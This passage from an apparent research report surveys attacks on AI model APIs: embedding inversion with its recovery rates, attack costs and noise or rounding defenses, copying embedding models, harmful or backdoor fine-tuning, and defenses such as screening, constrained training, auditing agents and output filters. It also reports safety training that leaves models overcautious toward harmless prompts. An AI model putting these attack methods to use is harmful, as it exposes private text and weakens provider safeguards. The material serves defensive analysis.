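In one example, the hidden text was a sentence about a German artist's birth. The first guess had the right name and country but the wrong day, year and town, and its similarity to the target was 0.85. The second guess corrected the year, the third lacked only a comma, and the fourth was exact.

The attacker needs the embedding model that produced the victim's vectors, both for training and for correcting guesses. Training requires millions of texts with their vectors, though at OpenAI's 2023 prices 5 million short passages cost only $35 to embed. Each correction uses e(x_t), the embedding of the current guess. If its similarity to the target vector is exactly 1, the guess is confirmed, since different texts almost never share a vector. Morris and colleagues found that a corrector given the embeddings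 of its guesses recovered 52.0% of texts exactly after 50 rounds, compared with 4.2% for one trained without them. The API supplies these embeddings to any paying customer, so the attacker doesn't need access to the victim's account.

### How much text comes back

The table shows the share of texts that Vec2Text recovered exactly. In the wider search, the attacker keeps several candidates in each round instead of one.

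| Embedding model and text | Average length | First guess | 50 rounds | 50 rounds, wider search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base (open), Wikipedia | 32 tokens | 0.0% | 40.6% | 92.0% |
| OpenAI ada-002, web passages | 32 tokens | 0.0% | 14.8% | 60.9% |
| OpenAI ada-002, web passages | 81 tokens | 0.6% | 3.4% | 8.0% |

The often quoted 92% exact recovery rate is for an open model. For OpenAI's model, the rate was 60.9%, and it fell to 8.0% for texts of about 60 words. Reconstructions of these longer texts still had most of the right words, with a word-overlap score of 84 out of 100. The researchers did not test texts longer than 128 tokens, although companies often embed longer passages.

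The Vec2Text paper also tests the method on hospital notes from MIMIC-III, a research database in which the patients' names had been replaced with invented ones. The test used the first 32 tokens of notes that contained a name. Vec2Text recovered 26.0% of these exactly and got the full name right in 89.2%, up from 10.8% for the first guess alone. It did worst on specific medical terms. The name recovery rate could well be lower for longer passages, where the name would be a smaller part of the text.

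### Replications and newer embedding models

Seputis and Langerak reran the 32-token test on GTR-base and got 94.0%, slightly more than the original. They couldn't repeat the 60.9% result because the original team never released the inversion model it had trained on 32-token texts. The released 128-token model recovered only 4.8%. This shows that an inversion model can fail badly on texts of a length it wasn't trained on, but it doesn't refute the original figure. An attacker who doesn't know the length could train several models and keep the guess whose vector is closest to the target, though this would take more computation. Results on several other collections were also lower than first reported, possibly because sample sizes and model versions differed.

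The replication also tested Vec2Text on embeddings of leaked passwords. Vec2Text recovered 36% of easy passwords, 22% of medium ones and 4% of hard ones from the OpenAI model's embeddings, but none from GTR-base embeddings. Each password was embedded on its own, whereas a password in a real database would more likely be part of a longer message.

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained Vec2Text for newer commercial embedding models and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. The table gives the share of texts recovered exactly, ignoring differences in capitalization and surrounding spaces.

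| Text | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short code snippets | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

These rates probably understate how much text a determined attacker could recover, since the search stopped after five corrections and kept one candidate per round. In 2023, 92% of texts were recovered from GTR-base embeddings, compared with only 9.0% of the Wikipedia passages here, though the training data also differed. The ranking of the models is uncertain because each result comes from a single training run. The high rate for health-related instructions may reflect stock phrasing and is weak evidence of the rate for patient records.

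Training the inversion model for text-embedding-3-small took about 308 GPU-hours. At the rental price that *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) gives for the same type of GPU, this would cost about $230, not including the embeddings.

### Inversion without training for each model

Vec2Text must be trained separately for each embedding model. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) presents an attack without this requirement. An ordinary language model proposes ways to continue a sentence, and the attacker embeds each version and keeps the 30 whose vectors are closest to the target. Later searches look for close variations on the best result. A separate correction model then improves the wording. It is trained only once and works for embedding models that weren't used in its training.

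The method recovers meaning better than wording. On web passages of 32 tokens, its word-overlap scores were between 50 and 60, compared with 96 for Vec2Text's best result on OpenAI's model. On the openings of emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company, GPT-4 judged that between 82% and 92% of reconstructions leaked something, depending on the embedding model. This was a lenient test, because any information about the email counted as a leak. The embedding model with the highest leakage, 92%, had a word-overlap score of only 21.6. Still, one garbled reconstruction revealed that the recipient had been promoted, and to what position.

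The attacker still needs to query the same embedding model. With the reported settings, one search embeds about 29,000 partial sentences (30 candidates × 30 continuations × 32 tokens), and a web passage takes about ten searches. After about 17 passages, the attacker has made as many queries as it takes to build Vec2Text's training set. The zero-shot method therefore suits an attacker who wants a few particular documents, while Vec2Text makes more sense for a whole database.

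Other attacks have different requirements. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes ALGEN, a 2025 method that uses a few leaked vectors and queries to the victim's embedding model to learn a linear map into the attacker's own vector space. Zero2Text (Kim et al., 2026) needs no leaked examples and updates its map as it receives query results. *Embedding Inference Attack* states that every reconstruction attack needs either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and vectors, but at least one attack needs neither.

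### Vectors from an unknown model

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who has a large set of stolen vectors but can't query the model that made them and doesn't know which model it was. The attacker knows only something general about the documents, such as that they are English text, and can freely use another embedding model.

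Two embedding models give the same text quite different vectors, but the relations between texts may be similar in both, much as two maps can show the same towns with north in different places. The researchers' method, vec2vec, looks for a translation that lines up the two arrangements. If F translates from the unknown space to the known one and G translates back, training favors

G(F(u)) ≈ u and F(u_i) · F(u_j) ≈ u_i · u_j.

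The first condition is that a round trip should return the original vector, and the second is that translation should preserve how similar two texts are. Another network is trained to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, which pushes F to produce vectors typical of the known space. None of this requires embeddings of the same text in both spaces.

For pairs of models built on different base models, the correct vector was the closest of 8,192 candidates to the translated vector 82% to 100% of the time on text like the training data, but only 1% to 60% of the time on medical records. The researchers then applied zero-shot inversion to translated vectors from 50 Enron emails. For the best pairs of models, GPT-4o classified up to 80% of the reconstructions as revealing something about the email.

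The attack needs many stolen vectors. In one test, the translation picked the right vector 1% of the time after training on 10,000 vectors from the unknown model, 81% after 50,000 and 92% after a million. Training was also unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs.

The medical and email tests also make the attack look easier than it would be in practice. The translators were trained on a million vectors that the "unknown" model had produced from Wikipedia-based text. An attacker who had stolen only a hospital's vectors wouldn't have those, and would have to align vectors of medical records in one space with vectors of public text in the other. Still, the result makes it unwise to rely on keeping the embedding model's name secret.

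### Adding noise

A company can add random noise to each vector before storing it:

v = e(x) + λε,

where each number in ε comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The table combines results for GTR-base from Morris and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues. Search quality runs from 0 to 1, and the reconstruction scores from 0 to 100. The two attacks use different measures and texts, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

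| Noise (λ) | Search quality | Vec2Text, matching phrases | Zero-shot attack, matching words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 | 54.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 | 52.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 | 53.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 32.2 |

Adding noise at λ = 0.01 did not weaken the zero-shot attack, though it had looked like an excellent defense in 2023 because it nearly stopped Vec2Text and reduced search quality by only 2%. For a vector of length 1 with 768 numbers, noise at this level has a length of about 0.01 × √768 = 0.28, so the noisy vector's similarity to the original is still about 0.96. That is high enough to find the right passage and to guide a search for its meaning. At λ = 0.1, the similarity drops to about 0.34 and retrieval stops working.

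Any noise-based defense would have difficulty avoiding this problem. An attacker with query access can embed a phrase such as "planned layoffs" and look for the closest stolen vectors, as the company's own search does. Noise that still lets the search work therefore won't stop this attack, though it can protect exact names and numbers from an attacker who hasn't prepared for the noise.

Rounding each number to 8 bits has a similar effect and needs no tuning. Seputis and Langerak found that rounding barely changed search quality on five collections. On one of them, Vec2Text's phrase-matching score fell from 63.1 to 20.7, but on another it fell only from 35.9 to 27.3. They warn that an attacker could train on rounded vectors to recover some of the lost detail.

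*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) mentions another defense, multiplying all vectors by a secret factor. If that factor is a single number, it gives little protection to embeddings that normally have length 1, because the attacker can divide each stolen vector by its length to recover the original.

### Encryption and access control

Ordinary encryption protects embeddings on stolen disks and backups unless the thief also gets the key. It doesn't protect them from the database host or an intruder on the running server, because the server normally has to decrypt the vectors to compare them. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted numbers, and Morris and colleagues cite a 2022 proposal by Kim, Lee and Oh to use it for comparing text embeddings. Such calculations are generally much slower than ordinary ones, which is a serious drawback when searching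 millions of vectors.

The simplest policy is to give stored vectors the same protection as their text, as Morris and colleagues recommend. An employee who may not read a file shouldn't be able to download its vector, and a company that deletes a customer's messages should delete their vectors too. Elaasar and Lopes likewise call for access controls and retention rules that suit the source text. This policy doesn't depend on which inversion method an attacker uses, but it removes much of the appeal of sending vectors instead of text to a host, since the company has to trust the host with either.

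### Copying an embedding model

Inversion harms the people whose text is in the database. A customer can also use an embedding API to harm the provider, by training a new model g to return the same vectors as the original. A simple way is to embed a large collection of texts and minimize

Σ_x ‖g(x) − e(x)‖².

Each request returns a thousand or more numbers for g to match, so it provides far more information for training the copy than a short text reply would. Unlike the attack on a language model's last layer, copying recovers none of the provider's weights, but it can give the attacker a substitute for the service.

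*Can't Hide Behind the API* estimates that copying a commercial embedding model costs less than $300. Embedding the training texts cost about $88 with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and $68 with Cohere's embed-english-v3.0. Renting a GPU for the larger of two copy sizes cost about $198. These figures don't measure quality, and a copy could still be worse at search than the original.

The paper advises providers to reveal few details of their models and to build them on a base model that outsiders can't guess, because a copy that starts from the same base may be easier to train. It also notes that Cohere had published embeddings of some public text collections, which give a copier free training data. These precautions might make copying harder, but a copier could still use the API, the main source of training data.

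A good copy of the embedding model could also help with inversion. Morris and colleagues suggest that an attacker could query the copy instead of the real model during the correction rounds. The provider would then see only the requests used to train the copy, and these could look like those of any customer embedding a large collection of documents.

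## Detecting and preventing harmful fine-tuning

A provider can remove logit bias or return fewer log-probabilities without hurting most of its customers. Fine-tuning is harder to make safe because attackers and honest customers both want a model that behaves like the examples they uploaded. The provider can intervene when a customer uploads training data, during training, before the model is deployed, and each time the model answers.

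### Screening the file

In dataset screening, a classifier normally checks the uploaded examples for prohibited content. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, describes a check for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the classifier finds any of these above a set severity, the job fails before training starts, and the customer gets a message naming the categories and is not charged. OpenAI also screens files. In the 2025 study by Murphy and colleagues, Amazon's Bedrock screened them but Google's Vertex AI did not, though either company may have changed its practice since.

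Screening requires few resources and stops crude attacks that use openly harmful files. But a classifier checks only the text of the examples, while the harm comes from how training on them changes the model. Egler and colleagues point out that some harmful datasets contain only examples that look harmless individually. They ran eight attack datasets through OpenAI's moderation service, which flagged nothing in most of them. In a file with 1% harmful examples, it flagged some text, but all of it came from the harmless 99%.

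A provider could instead screen training examples for their likely effect on the model. *DataShield* (2026) tries to find the samples, and the segments of their answers, that may damage a model's safety behavior. This addresses the risk more directly than searching for forbidden subjects, and it could also help honest customers whose harmless data would accidentally weaken the model's refusals.

Screening mistakes also affect honest customers. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer says OpenAI rejected training files as unsafe although they contained nothing prohibited, and asks what triggers the block. Another complains about paying to prepare a dataset that OpenAI blocked a month later. These are anecdotes, and nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the files were as clean as their owners believed. Still, developers can't easily fix a file if they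 don't know which examples caused the rejection.

### Mixing in safety examples

The provider controls the training, so it can add its own safety examples to the customer's file. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) provide early evidence for this approach in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca, then fine-tuned three open base models on each mixture. Most of the safety examples paired a harmful request with a refusal.

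Without added safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions that the researchers read. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples made the answers much less harmful, and the abstract gives the useful amount as 3% of the data. Scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. On one set of yes-or-no reading questions, LLaMA 7B scored 77.16% with no safety examples and 77.09% with 2,000.

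However, the model trained with 2,000 safety examples gave overcautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as a question about killing weeds. Training on refusals of harmful questions ("How do I…?") also protected the model less well against harmful instructions ("Write a guide to…") than training on refusals of instructions did, so a provider needs safety examples in many forms.

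Mixing in safety examples is a sensible default for honest customers but a weak defense against attackers. The 3% figure comes from a study whose customer data contained nothing harmful for the safety examples to counteract. When half the file was harmful, as in the test by Qi and colleagues, safety examples preserved only some of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

### Restraining what training can change

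Other defenses leave the training file unchanged and limit how much training can change the model. For example, a loss from Qi and colleagues penalizes changes to the first few tokens of an answer. It protected against ordinary harmful fine-tuning but not the overfitting attack. Such a penalty also offers little protection against planted behavior, since a slanted answer can start exactly as a fair one would and become hostile in its second sentence.

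The strength of such a penalty can vary during training. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) fine-tuned five models on 300 harmful examples for 20 epochs. Ordinary training raised the attack success rate from near zero to over 96% on every model. A fixed penalty protected the models only partly, while an adaptive one kept the rate close to its starting level. Because the training file contained only harmful examples, this experiment can't show whether the adaptive penalty also interferes with legitimate learning.

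A third approach limits the directions in which the weights may move. Let u be the change that training wants to make, written as a list of numbers, and let d be a direction of length 1 that matters for safety. The part of u that lies along d is (u · d)d, so the provider can remove it and apply

u′ = u − (u · d)d.

SaLoRA, a 2025 method, removes a safety direction from the gradient at every training step. If the update is u = (3, 4) and the safety direction is d = (1, 0), the model moves by (0, 4). SafeLoRA, from 2024, acts after training. It projects the changes in selected layers onto a set of directions associated with safety and discards the rest. In the same example, keeping only the part along d would give (3, 0). Removing one direction out of thousands barely restricts training. Keeping only a few makes the model safer but may discard task improvements the customer paid for. *A Guardrail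 for Safety Preservation* (2025) reports that its own method of this type, GuardSpace, kept safety and improved task performance.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, object that most defenses control only an average. Suppose the provider holds 100 safety examples, and Δ_i is the rise in the loss on example i since fine-tuning began. If Δ_i is 0 for 90 of them and 0.5 for the other ten, the average rise is only 0.05, yet the model has become noticeably less likely to give the safe answer in a tenth of the cases. Their method limits the share of examples that get worse by more than a tolerance τ:

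(1/n) Σ_i 1[Δ_i > τ] ≤ α.

The method sets τ to 0.1 and α to 5%, so the model in the example would break the limit. The count jumps from one value to the next, so training can't follow it directly. The method replaces it with a continuous function that is never smaller than the count. If the customer's next gradient step would raise that function too fast, the software makes the smallest correction that prevents it. This roughly doubles the time each step takes.

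The provider can also harden the model before customers fine-tune it. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) argues for this on practical grounds. Repairing a model after harmful fine-tuning is difficult because the provider may not know which examples did the damage or whether someone will fine-tune the model again. Hardening it beforehand requires no access to customers' files and adds no overhead when the model answers. Vaccine (2024) disturbs the model's internal representations during safety training so that it learns to tolerate later changes. Booster (2024) trains the model so that a step of harmful fine-tuning would help the attacker less.

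### Safety kept and task performance lost

Entesari and Fazlyab compared their method with seven of these defenses on three open models. They built files of 1,000 examples, half of them harmful and half from an ordinary task, and trained the models on each file for 20 epochs. They then used a moderation model to assess the trained models' answers to 700 other harmful prompts. The table gives the averages over three runs for Qwen-3.5-4B on two of the three tasks. Lisa alternates between training on the customer's data and on safety data, SafeGrad removes the part of each training step that conflicts with a safety gradient, and AsFT penalizes movement away from a safety direction.

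| Defense | Harmful answers, sentiment task | Task accuracy | Harmful answers, school mathematics | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 35.0% | 94.0% | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| None | 54.6% | 97.3% | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| Vaccine | 68.8% | 96.3% | 69.7% | 37.8% |
| Booster | 66.5% | 94.3% | 71.5% | 42.7% |
| SaLoRA | 54.0% | 97.5% | 65.6% | 65.5% |
| Lisa | 48.9% | 96.8% | 53.2% | 29.0% |
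| SafeGrad | 44.5% | 96.7% | 49.5% | 54.2% |
| SafeLoRA | 36.3% | 95.2% | 35.8% | 13.5% |
| AsFT | 37.1% | 95.2% | 34.8% | 13.8% |
| Limit on worsened examples | 34.0% | 95.7% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

Several defenses seem to have little effect on performance in the sentiment task, but the model could already do that task before fine-tuning. Mathematics is a better test because the model had something to learn. SafeLoRA and AsFT kept the model safe there but left it slightly worse at mathematics than before fine-tuning. SaLoRA let the model learn but gave no protection. The new method was somewhat more accurate than SafeLoRA and AsFT, but its 26.7% accuracy varied by about 11 points between runs and is far below the 63.3% from undefended training. SafeGrad may be the most useful compromise for a customer who needs the mathematics, but its model still gave harmful answers to half the harmful prompts.

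Vaccine and Booster made this model more harmful than no defense did, but the ranking doesn't carry over to other models. On Qwen-3.5-9B, Booster led to fewer harmful answers than undefended training (61.9% against 68.1%) and about twice the mathematics accuracy (59.7%).

The starting point in these experiments was also weak. Before fine-tuning on the tasks, Entesari and Fazlyab gave each model an extra round of safety training, meant to supply a safe reference. But it raised the share of harmful answers from 43.4% to 54.6% on Qwen-3.5-9B, and from 55.3% to 78.6% on Llama-3.1-8B, so a defense that holds Llama at that level preserves very little safety. Screening should also catch a file in which half the examples are openly harmful, so the results with fewer harmful examples are closer to what a provider would face. With 5% harmful examples in the sentiment file, the smaller Qwen model gave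 42.5% harmful answers after undefended training and 31.1% with the new method.

Another problem is that the inventors of a defense usually run the comparison themselves and find that their method does best. *TamperBench* (2026) provides some independent checks. It reproduced a published result for T-Vaccine, a variant of Vaccine, in which Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers 7% of the time and had 91.2% task accuracy after fine-tuning on a file with 10% harmful data. It found no evidence that RSN-Tune, which retrains neurons linked to safety, helps against harmless fine-tuning, even with the original code.

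*Safety Anchor* (2026) found that existing defenses collapsed under persistent fine-tuning, some by the fifth epoch, and reports that its own held for 50. Providers can respond now by capping the number of epochs. Li and colleagues paired attacks and defenses from different stages of fine-tuning and found that a defense built for one stage rarely worked against attacks from the others.

All these defenses measure safety by how a model answers harmful requests, so they would miss a model that still refuses those requests but has learned to slander a politician or write insecure code.

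### Testing the tuned model

After training, the provider can test the new model with questions before releasing it. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes such tests for customers who still have access to its service. The tests cover categories including violence and sexual content, each with its own pass threshold. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category failed. Microsoft runs simulated conversations with the tuned model and refuses to deploy it if the rate of harmful answers exceeds a limit that customers can't change.

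Testing catches some damage that screening can't, because it doesn't depend on whether the training examples looked harmful. A model that lost its refusals by training on recipes would fail if it answered enough of the harmful test requests. But a test that covers four categories of harmful content doesn't check for political slant or a planted web address, and a backdoored model gives good answers until someone supplies the trigger. Both companies tell customers to run their own evaluations, which would help an honest developer with a poisoned file if the developer knew what to look for.

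Thresholds also produce inconsistent results for models near the cutoff. In the OpenAI forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer described retraining GPT-4.1 mini on a dataset that had passed before, with the same settings and random seed, and the new model failed. A reply said OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again.

### An agent that audits the job

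Data screening and model testing don't use each other's results. In October 2025, Egler and colleagues proposed giving both the data and the model to an auditing agent, a language model that uses tools to investigate a fine-tuning job and then scores its risk from 0 to 10. The provider flags every job that scores at or above a threshold.

The agent was Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions but no special training. It could use these tools in any order and as often as it liked:

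- view single examples from the training file;
- get a summary of the whole file, which a smaller model prepares in chunks of 100 examples;
- put the same question to the original model and the tuned one, and compare the answers;
- run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests on either model;
- run that benchmark in a form adapted to the training file, for example with a system prompt found in it;
- write and run Python code.

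The adapted benchmark is the most important addition. An auditor that notices a strange phrase repeated through the training file can add it to the benchmark's harmful requests and check whether the tuned model stops refusing them. A fixed test almost certainly would not include that phrase.

The researchers fine-tuned 13 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service. Eight were attacks, including ones that planted a backdoor, caused emergent misalignment, or hid a few harmful examples in a large file of ordinary ones. The other five were harmless. Two were trained on general instructions or helpful answers, one on proteins and disease, one on Kashmiri text, and one on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, for a total of 160 audits of attacks and 100 of harmless models per set.

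The next table shows the share of attack audits that the agent flagged. Each column uses a threshold at which the agent wrongly flags at most the stated share of harmless audits.

| Tools | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to both models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
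| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions, adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Data, questions, summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Data, questions, adapted benchmark, summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of these and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

With the full set, the agent caught 56.2% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 23.1% when it could only view the data. It caught every attack at least some of the time, and for many it could explain how the attack worked. The low figures for the standard benchmark indicate how much an ordinary test of the tuned model would miss.

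More tools didn't always help the auditor. A determined auditor can often get a harmless model to misbehave, as it might with a model that was never fine-tuned, and then report this as evidence against the customer. Some complaints about harmless models had a real basis. The Kashmiri model occasionally failed to refuse, and the auditor objected to the protein model because it mistook the training data for false medical information.

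### What one audit changes

The full agent's detection rate falls from 56.2% to 6.2% if no false positives are allowed. The headline result used a threshold of 9, at which the agent flagged about 90 of the 160 attack audits and one of the 100 harmless audits, a false positive rate of 1%. Avoiding that one false positive requires a threshold of 10, at which the agent flags only about ten of the attack audits.

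The false positive rate is therefore very uncertain. Even if the audits had been independent, one error in 100 would be consistent with a true rate from nearly zero to about 5%. They weren't really independent, because the agent audited the same five models repeatedly. Real customers also use thousands of kinds of data, some of which will look stranger to an auditor than Kashmiri.

For the same reason, it isn't clear which set of tools is best. With no false positives allowed, the agent with only data, questions and the adapted benchmark caught 45.3%. Egler and colleagues also tried a "super-agent", which reads the reports of ten audits and investigates further. With only the data and questions to both models, it caught 49.4% without a false positive, while a single agent with the same tools caught 5.6%. Combining audits seems promising because single audits of the same model varied so much.

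An audit with data and questions took several minutes and cost about $1. Audits with the larger tool sets or the super-agent cost more. The researchers' fine-tuning jobs cost $120 on average, so a $1 audit would add about 1% to the cost of a typical job, but it costs more than five times as much as the ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### If one job in a thousand is malicious

Even a 1% false positive rate causes trouble when attacks are rare. Suppose a provider receives 100,000 jobs and 100 are malicious. Nobody outside the companies knows the true share, so these numbers are only an illustration. The full agent would catch about 56 of the 100 malicious jobs. It would also flag 1% of the other 99,900, or 999 harmless ones. The share of flags that are right is

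56 / (56 + 999) ≈ 5%.

A provider that blocked every flagged job would turn away about 18 honest customers for each attacker it stopped, and 44 attackers would still get through. Loosening the threshold to a 5% false positive rate would catch four more attackers but flag 4,995 harmless jobs, and only about 1% of flags would be correct. Reducing false alarms would help more. If the false positive rate fell to 0.1% and the agent still caught as many attackers, 36% of flags would be correct.

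With these error rates, a flag is better used to start a review than to end a customer's access. Reviewers would look at 1,055 flagged jobs instead of 100,000. At half an hour each, that is about 13 weeks of work for one person, which a large company could manage. The agent's report can include the suspicious examples and the two models' answers to the same request, and the reviewer could reproduce a harmful answer in a minute. The reviewer could also look at the account's history or ask the customer what the model is for, neither of which the agent could do.

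Repeating the audit on flagged jobs could clear many false alarms before a person sees them. In the experiment, only one of the 100 audits of harmless models reached the threshold. The other 19 audits of that model all scored lower, so repeating the audit would have shown that the high score was unusual. Repeat audits would also clear some attackers, since the agent often missed attacks, and the provider would have to choose how many high scores to require.

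Reviewers need options between approval and a ban. A company whose harmless data has weakened its model's refusals has done nothing wrong, but the provider shouldn't release the model as it is. The provider could retrain the model with safety examples mixed in, or release it with stricter filters. Review also reduces customers' privacy, because staff would read their files. Microsoft says its automatic evaluations don't store training data and record only whether the model is deployable. A reviewer would have nothing to examine under that policy.

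Human review doesn't catch the 44 malicious jobs that the agent didn't flag. The attackers who submitted those jobs can use their models immediately, and any attackers the provider does catch may return with new accounts and altered files. Egler and colleagues expect attackers to adapt to the agent, although their own attempts to distract it failed.

### Filtering what tuned models write

An output classifier checks a model's answers before the user gets them. Fine-tuning can't remove it, because the customer's training changes only the model that generates the answers. The classifier also treats a tuned model's harmful answers, such as bomb-making instructions, the same way whether they result from a malicious training file, an accident or a trigger phrase.

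Microsoft's *Default safety policies* describes filters for hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, protected material and prompt injection. By default, they apply to every Azure OpenAI model, including fine-tuned ones, except the speech model Whisper. Customers can configure the filters for each deployment. A provider that relies on filtering to contain risky fine-tuned models would want to keep control of those settings, as Microsoft does with the thresholds for the tests it runs after training.

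The best recent figure for output filtering comes from models that customers hadn't fine-tuned. *Internal Safety Collapse in LLMs and Coding Agents* (2026) tested several defenses on prompts that look like ordinary work but lead models to produce harmful text. Four defenses that examined or altered the input let every prompt through. Qwen3Guard, which read the output, flagged an average of 94.4% of the chatbots' responses as unsafe. This is good evidence that harm can be obvious in a response even when the request seems harmless. However, the detection rate could differ for fine-tuned models, whose harmful responses may look different, and the figure doesn't measure how often the filter would interrupt harmless responses.

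Direct evidence on tuned models is less encouraging. *TrojanPraise* (2026) found that existing filters did not stop every harmful answer from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini models tuned through a commercial service. Filters that look for dangerous content also can't be expected to detect a hostile but polite answer about a politician, or a subtle flaw in a long program.

Filtering has an advantage over an audit before release because the provider can check the same model many times. If a classifier catches only half of a model's harmful answers, and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses ten in a row is 1 in 1,024. A provider that counts flags for each tuned model, instead of just blocking single answers, could therefore find one that the audit missed and withdraw it after its first few harmful answers. The calculation fails if the classifier misses all of a model's harmful answers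 for the same reason. Egler and colleagues left monitoring of tuned models in use to future work, so nobody has yet measured how much it would add to their agent's 56.2% detection rate.

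## Deciding which functions to offer, and to whom

Screening, audits and filters keep a function available but let some attacks through. A provider can also withdraw the function, weaken it, or offer it only to customers it knows. Anthropic withdrew prefilling from its newer models, Google weakened its fine-tuning service by raising the minimum learning rate, and OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages.

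### OpenAI's fine-tuning timetable

OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the page where the company lists planned shutdowns, gives three dates for self-serve fine-tuning:

- Since May 7, 2026, organizations that had never run a fine-tuning job can't start one.
- Since July 2, 2026, neither can organizations that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- From January 6, 2027, no customer will be able to start one.

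OpenAI serves each tuned model until it retires the base model. It set October 23, 2026, as the end date for tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini. According to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), OpenAI announced on October 14 that it would remove GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, their mini versions and the tuned versions of these models from the API on January 14, 2027. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), which collected dates from the providers' pages in mid-November, gives the same date for the base models. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 at the last opportunity will therefore have about a week to use the result.

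OpenAI says it is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning because fewer customers need to fine-tune. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes an email in which OpenAI told developers that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are much better at following instructions and formats, and that "Prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster".

The quoted passages don't mention safety. OpenAI announced the closure less than a year after Murphy and colleagues published their jailbreak-tuning results, but the timing alone is poor evidence of a connection. Within a month of that announcement, OpenAI also said it would close its Evals platform, its Agent Builder and its store of reusable prompts, so the closure looks more like part of a general reduction in developer products. One developer guessed in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*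 that OpenAI was short of computing power, and another suggested in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* that it wanted to save money.

The October notice is harder to interpret. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. OpenAI gave customers three months' notice, and Digital Matters points out that it didn't explain why.

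OpenAI's closure of self-serve fine-tuning will prevent new attacks by that route, whatever the reason for it. The timetable doesn't cover models that OpenAI might tune for selected customers under contract, so fine-tuning may continue for a much smaller group.

### The Assistants API closed, but its functions remain

Pelrine and colleagues built their food delivery assistant on the Assistants API, which OpenAI closed on August 26, 2026, a year after announcing the date. The closure didn't remove the functions they attacked, because OpenAI had planned since March 2025 to bring all of the old service's features to its newer Responses API.

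A developer who moves an assistant to the Responses API can still connect it to functions and documents, so the same kinds of attack remain possible and the developer's software still needs the same checks. Any safety benefit from closing an API depends on whether the provider removes the feature or only moves it elsewhere.

### What other companies offer

OpenAI's decision doesn't end fine-tuning of its models, because Microsoft also sells it. In a blog post, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), Microsoft said it would be the only provider of fine-tuning for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from April 2026. It limited this to customers who had started fine-tuning them by March 31. They can use their tuned GPT-4o models until March 31, 2027, about 11 weeks after OpenAI stops serving its own. For tuned GPT-4.1 models, Microsoft promised a further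 year of service after training ends.

Sawers reported in May 2026 that Google still offered fine-tuning of Gemini through Vertex AI, and that customers could fine-tune Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Thinking Machines, founded by former OpenAI staff, launched a training service called Tinker in October 2025. It trains open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and lets customers download the results.

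| Company | What customers can fine-tune | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 models | Active existing customers, until January 6, 2027 |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini models | GPT-4o models for existing customers only |
| Google | Gemini models, through Vertex AI | Enterprise service |
| Amazon | Anthropic's Claude models, through Bedrock | Enterprise service |
| Thinking Machines | Open-weight models, through Tinker | Customers can keep the trained weights |

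The table describes Microsoft's offer as of February 2026 and Google's and Amazon's as of May, and these may have changed since. Each company also decides which models to include. When Murphy and colleagues ran their tests in 2025, the strongest Claude model that customers could fine-tune was Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, although Anthropic had already released much more capable ones.

An attacker who loses access to one service can try another, which may have weaker checks. A company that withdraws a function on its own therefore protects its own models better than it protects the public. When one company trains a model and another sells fine-tuning for it, they have to agree on who screens the training files, tests the tuned models and investigates abuse.

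### The case for restricting fine-tuning

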